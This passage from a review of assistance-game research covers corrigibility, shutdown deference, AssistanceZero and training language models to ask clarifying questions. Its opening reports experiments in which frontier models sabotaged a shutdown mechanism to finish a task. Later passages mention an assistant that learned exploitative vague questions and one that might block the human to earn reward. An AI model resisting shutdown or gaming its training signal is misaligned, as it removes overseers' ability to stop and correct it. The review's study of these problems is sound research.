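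In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, language models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than in the user's message. Models are supposed to give the system prompt priority, so writing a priority down evidently doesn't ensure that a trained model follows it. These models weren't built to play assistance games, so the experiments don't test the theory of deference.

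Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks five objectives in a similar way. Deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness and low impact each have a separate term that outweighs the task reward. The term for keeping the switch accessible addresses Carey's case of a robot that avoids its switch. Nayebi claims to prove that the design is corrigible in an off-switch game where the players see different things, and extends the guarantees to games with several steps.

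A rule of this kind gives up some reward whenever the assistant is right and the human is wrong. If the robot is correctly 99 per cent sure that the papers are rubbish and the owner errs one time in ten, always deferring earns 8.88 instead of 9.6, a loss of 0.72. But if there is a probability m that the robot's hypotheses are badly wrong and throwing out the papers would certainly lose 30, deferring reduces the expected loss in that case from 30 to 3. Always deferring is then better overall if 27m is greater than 0.72(1 − m), which means m is above about 2.6 per cent. The designer has to make this calculation because a robot that assigns zero probability to its own error will always conclude that it should act.

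## Whether the behaviours appear in large games and with real people

Most of the evidence so far comes from games with a few possible goals, where a computer can find the best policy or get close. A useful assistant would have to deal with far more possible goals, and with people whose behaviour its designers can only approximate.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

To solve an assistance POMDP exactly, a planner has to track the probability of every θ and choose the best action for every belief it might reach. This is easy when the owner wants either coffee or tea. But if a goal consists of 30 independent yes-or-no details, there are about a billion possible goals, and each further detail doubles the number. The number of possible histories also grows quickly, since a person choosing among ten actions at each step can produce ten billion different sequences in ten steps. Laidlaw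 and colleagues cite results from 1987 and 2003 showing that this kind of planning is intractable in general, and say that earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals.

The search is larger still for designers who want the best pair of policies instead of the best response to a fixed human. In the repeated game of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, where the assistant sees one human action per round and responds to it, the number of possible pairs of policies is

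|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|^|Aᴴ|

which comes to 10³⁰ for 20 goals and ten actions each.

The paper's algorithms avoid checking them all. In this game the assistant's policy works like a menu, with one response for each thing the human can do, and the human picks whichever entry suits their θ. A new entry helps less when the menu already has good ones. Because of these diminishing returns, an efficient algorithm can guarantee that the two players eventually average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best pair's average reward per round. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. Some games, such as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's action-separable games, are much easier.

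Over T rounds, the total shortfall below the 63 per cent level grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks, but halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared codebook that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the total grows only as about √T, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

These guarantees don't carry over to real people because they require the human to follow a particular algorithm and change policy only rarely, so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which the usual definition of an assistance game rules out. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but not in reaction to what has happened. Each round is a single exchange, so the assistant never has to decide whether to wait or ask.

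### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate a best response rather than compute it exactly. Their Minecraft game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A player can do nothing, move, place a block or break one. This gives over 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are valid at any moment. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans for the house.

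If d(s, θ) is the smallest number of blocks that the players must place or break to turn state s into the house θ, the reward for a step is

d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

where s′ is the next state. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. An assistant that thinks a block is right with probability p therefore expects an immediate reward of 2p − 1 for placing it, which is positive when p is above one half.

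Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search over future moves. AlphaZero has to know what each move leads to and who has won. An assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or what a block is worth, so AssistanceZero's network predicts both. It reads the history of the game and has four outputs:

- the probability of each type of block in each cell of the finished house;
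- the probability of each action the human might take next;
- the probability of each action the assistant might choose;
- the total reward still to come.

The first output is an approximate belief over θ. It treats each cell separately, so it needs only 11,000 numbers instead of 10⁴⁰⁰, but it can't represent the fact that the walls are either all wood or all stone. However, the network makes a new prediction after every action, so if the human places one wooden block, the network can change its prediction for every wall.

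Before each move, the assistant runs a series of simulations:

1. It picks an action, favouring those with a high estimated value and those the network recommends but the search has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the next state and estimates the reward.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined. There it uses the network's estimate of the reward still to come, and revises the values of the actions that led there.

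The estimate in step 3 is

R̂(h, aᴴ, aᴿ) = Σ p̂(θ | h′) R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

with the sum over θ. Here h is the history so far, h′ is the same history with the simulated actions added, and p̂ is the network's prediction. Since the prediction depends on h′, the search can take account of what the assistant would learn from the human's next action. QMDP simply assumes that the assistant will learn everything.

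The network learns from games with a simulated human. The training program uses the plan of each house to correct the network's predictions, but the assistant has no access to the plan while it plays.

### What the assistants built

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant in 1,000 games with houses it hadn't seen in training. The simulated human imitated real players. In the table, the human's actions are placing or breaking blocks, and "memory" means the network could carry information forward from earlier steps.

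| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with an extra signal for correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

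AssistanceZero saved the human about a fifth of their actions, and more of the house got built. Search was useful in training, but the last row shows that the trained network could choose equally good actions without it, so the gains didn't come from extra computation during the game. In a smaller test, AssistanceZero contributed nothing without memory, which makes sense because the assistant has to piece together the design of the house from many small clues.

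### Why PPO learned to do nothing

PPO makes actions that have led to higher reward more likely. The reward is noisy here because it includes the human's successes and mistakes, which the assistant influences only indirectly. Even a sensible guess loses a point when it is wrong, and games last up to 1,500 steps. Early in training, the assistant places and breaks blocks more or less at random, and the clearest pattern in its rewards is that this loses points, so it learns to stop building before it has learned to predict the house.

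Several facts count against reading this result as caution. PPO was able to build, since it easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan. The game also gives an assistant little reason to be cautious. Breaking a wrong block earns back the point lost by placing it, so a mistake mostly wastes time, and the game has no irreversible loss like that of the heap of papers. Most importantly, AssistanceZero started with the same uncertainty and the same simulated human, and earned more by building, so doing nothing wasn't the best policy.

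PPO doesn't have the same trouble in small games, as an experiment later in this section shows. The changes that helped it in Minecraft also have a drawback. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own actions is no longer playing an assistance game, and could have a reason to stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

### Finding a model of the human

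An assistant that responds well to a simulated human may not respond well to a real one. To build their simulated humans, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people. The person built alone in half the games and had help from an experienced player in the other half. The table compares four of the eight models they tried. A model's prediction error (cross-entropy) is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what people did when building alone.

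| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| Maximises reward, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

The two human models that maximise reward built far too fast and predicted people's actions badly. When the researchers paired each assistant with every human model, the assistants trained with these two did worst. This is a reason for caution about the smaller experiments, many of which model humans as noisily rational. The pure imitators predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. The combined model had almost the same prediction error as the imitators and built at a realistic speed, so the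 researchers used it to train the assistant for their human study.

They also compared this assistant with one trained to copy simulated people building houses, and then to copy the experienced player acting as a helper. With the combined human model, the copying assistant built 2.9 per cent of the house and the AssistanceZero assistant built 26 per cent. Copying corresponds to the early stages of training a chatbot. The comparison leaves out RLHF, which is hard to apply here because people can't easily judge a single step to the left or right.

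### The study with people

In the human study, sixteen people each built one house five times. The first attempt was practice. They then built it alone, with the copying assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They weren't told anything about the helpers.

| Helper | Average helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Copying assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero assistant | 3.1 |
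| Expert human | 4.0 |

People needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They were also impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one example from Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant builds the walls too high, the person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then breaks the others.

This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a goal from what a real person does, start work before it knows the whole plan and revise its belief after a mistake. The evidence about corrections is weaker than the evidence about saved effort because it consists of examples and participants' comments. The researchers describe the assistant as understanding pragmatic communication, but a literal robot, which doesn't expect to be taught, could draw the same conclusion from one broken block if it knew that walls usually have level tops.

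The study leaves several of the other behaviours untested. The assistant can't ask questions in words, so the results don't show whether it would choose relevant ones. It could place a block to see whether the person removes it, much as the agents trained by Woodward and colleagues used their movements to ask questions, but the ratings and action counts wouldn't show this. Nobody ordered the assistant to stop, so the study doesn't test whether it would obey. Because the players can undo almost everything, the game also doesn't test whether an assistant would hold back from irreversible harm.

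### People who are still finding out what they want

Even an excellent model of how people act on their preferences fails if they don't yet know their preferences. An owner who has just bought four unfamiliar kinds of coffee can't usefully answer "which one do you want?" *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation. In each round the human requests one of several options, and the robot provides that option or a different one. Only the human learns how good it was, so the robot has to infer this from the requests.

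If the owner already knows which coffee is best and only occasionally requests another kind by mistake, the robot can serve whichever kind the owner has requested most often. It will then make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail permanently if the owner is still learning. Suppose the best coffee happens to taste bad the first time. The owner requests another kind, the robot keeps serving that, and neither tries the best one again. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen with an owner who always requests whatever has been best so far. A robot that accounts for the fact that the owner is learning can avoid this by occasionally serving each of the other kinds.

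A person who learns badly alone can be easier to help than one who learns well. Someone who requests the same coffee after a good cup and a different one after a bad cup never settles on one coffee, because even the best is sometimes bad. But the robot can work out from each request whether the last cup was good, so it can choose as well as if it had tasted every cup itself.

Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated humans in games of 50 rounds. Each round offered four options, and each choice earned a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward.

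| How the simulated human learns | Robot has the right model | Robot thinks the human already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

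In four of the five cases, a robot built on the assumption that the human already knew did more harm than good. The last row shows a small loss even with the right model. This loss comes from imperfect training, since the robot could have matched the human by obeying. All these robots learned with PPO, which worked well in most cases because the games were so small.

Assuming the wrong type of learner was also harmful in many cases. But a robot trained for humans who usually pick the option that has worked best so far helped all four kinds of imperfect learner, so the robot's model of the human may not have to be exactly right.

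In another version, the robot had to choose in each round between acting and letting the human act. It first tried out options for the human's benefit, then stepped back and watched, and finally acted on what it had learned. The opening phase appeared only when the robot's model of the human allowed for learning. Such an assistant holds back in the middle of the task rather than at the start, when the human has nothing to tell it yet. No real people took part, and Chan and colleagues say their simple learning rules are only stand-ins for human behaviour.

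### People with unknown biases

A person may know what they want and still act on it in a way the assistant doesn't expect. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, give the assistant a joint belief over the person's reward parameters and their biases, and both change with each response:

new belief in (θ, bias) ∝ old belief × probability of this response given θ and the bias

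For example, suppose an assistant helps someone plan a day out and recommends a distant museum. The person likes museums with probability 0.5. People who like museums accept nine times in ten and others one time in ten, but half of all people refuse to consider anything far from their current route. The person rejects the museum. An assistant that ignores this bias against distant places estimates a 0.1 probability that the person likes museums. One that allows for it estimates 0.37, and can learn more by recommending a museum nearby.

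The assistant in this design mostly gives advice, and the person decides. In simulations, the person picks the best action they can think of, then compares it with the assistant's suggestion. In one task, simulated people chose among 100 sights for a day trip, and about half of them refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their itinerary. After 18 actions or answers from the person, trips planned with the assistant's advice were significantly better than those from any method that took over the planning. Assistants that assumed everyone had this bias, or that nobody did, were significantly worse from about 11 interactions onwards.

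The other task was to manage stock for a shop whose owner was too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. Owners earned 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with advice. A planner that knew the true reward function and acted alone earned 187.6. An assistant that acted by itself but could hand back control when unsure earned 163.1. De Peuter and Kaski included this last assistant to represent earlier assistance games, and also let it infer biases.

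They attribute much of the advantage to people being able to ignore bad advice, whereas a bad action takes effect. But this protects only people who recognise bad advice, and it requires their attention at every step. When the simulated people could take only a few actions, assistants that acted directly did better. On the day trips, an assistant that could both advise and act got better results with fewer interactions. This was partly because it could bypass people whose bias made them refuse good suggestions, though bypassing them also meant they could not refuse bad ones.

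The simulated people all behaved as the assistant's model assumed, although the assistant didn't know their preferences and biases. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens when the model is wrong, and they doubt that anyone could build a perfect model of a person. They also cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone doesn't always distinguish preferences from biases. For example, someone who rejects every distant museum may be biased towards nearby sights, or may really dislike walking.

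### Whether training can produce the right kind of reasoning

Shah, who has made many of the arguments for assistance, has given a different reason for not working on it. He thinks assistance games are a good framework but doubts that they offer a solution if advanced AI comes from scaling up deep learning. Training a neural network is in effect a search for a program that scores well, and the intelligence lies in the program the search finds. For the safety benefits of assistance, that program would itself have to stay uncertain about what people want and learn from their behaviour. Designers can't choose this, because they control only what the program does on the training inputs. Many different programs behave the same way on those inputs, and only some of them reason like a player of an assistance game. Shah would be more interested if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning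 or search.

AssistanceZero may not answer the objection, even though it predicts the goal explicitly and searches over future actions, because it worked equally well when the researchers turned the search off. Without the search, it is a trained network that outputs actions, which is the kind of program Shah has in mind. Researchers can read its predictions of the house, but its choice of action does not necessarily depend on them. REVOIR, the assistant by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, fits Shah's preference better because it explicitly compares asking with acting each time, although language models still supply its beliefs.

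Laidlaw and colleagues nevertheless propose to train language models in assistance games. The actions would be the messages in a conversation, and θ would be a written description of a task that only the user can see. A second language model would play the user, perhaps after extra training on real conversations. A third would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Since the reward would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions. It would also gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would score it against the real goal. In the programming version, θ would be a set of tests, and some could be hidden even from the user to give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed.

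### Later tests with language models

The closest test of the proposal so far comes from Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They started with very detailed descriptions of images, removed some of the details and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what it asked. It then wrote a description for an image generator, and a judge checked which of the missing details it had recovered. The reward was

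Σ wᵢ χᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where both sums run over the missing details, wᵢ is the importance of detail i, and χᵢ is 1 if the assistant recovered it and 0 otherwise. The researchers also varied how many questions the simulated user would put up with.

They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, in this way and tested it in 456 sessions in which 76 people tried to reproduce reference images. People who used the trained assistant got significantly closer matches than those who used the original model, with fewer questions and in less time. This is direct evidence that training on a shared reward can teach a language model to ask better questions of real people. But the participants had a picture of exactly what they were meant to want, and a mistake did no lasting harm. The assistant also asked all its questions before it wrote anything, which makes it a two-phase system in Shah's sense, so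 the study doesn't show that training would produce the pie-making robot's mixture of work and questions.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes a related method in which the assistant can ask a clarifying question, give one answer, or give answers for several interpretations. Designers can make it ask more or less often by changing the penalty for each question.

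Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) varied only the simulator in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, and found that these methods depend on how realistic the simulated user is. The simulator and the judges who set the reward knew what the user wanted from a real conversation, but the assistant didn't. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and another had learned from real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained assistant 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58 per cent of the time.

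On a set of real users' tasks judged by language models, an assistant trained with a role-playing model beat the untrained assistant 61 per cent of the time, and a larger role-playing model raised this only to 63 per cent. Enlarging the realistic simulator raised the win rate of the assistant trained with it from 68 to 75 per cent. The extra training on real conversations that Laidlaw and colleagues mention as a possibility may therefore be necessary for general conversation. Pranav M R and colleagues did get good results from a simulator that worked from instructions, perhaps because answering factual questions about a picture leaves less room for unrealistic behaviour.

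A simulated user who is too helpful can teach an assistant to ask bad questions. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, the simulated user answered "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of the task. The assistant learned to repeat such vague questions, which worked on the simulated user but were useless when it needed a specific detail. The problem was the model of the human, as it is with robots that wrongly expect to be taught. The researchers instead trained the assistant with a stricter simulated user.

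Training can also make an assistant hold back without any attempt to infer the user's reward. The coding assistant from *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* made 38 per cent fewer suggestions than the baseline, and the 18 programmers in the study accepted a larger share of them.

These experiments show that training can produce some of the outward behaviour of a good assistant, but they don't answer Shah's objection. An assistant may ask a question because it is tracking several possible goals, or because training rewarded it for asking after similar requests. The two kinds of assistant would behave alike until they faced a situation that training hadn't covered. Suh and colleagues saw a small version of this problem: assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse when tested with the more realistic one, while the assistant trained with the realistic simulator also did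 well with the role-playing ones.
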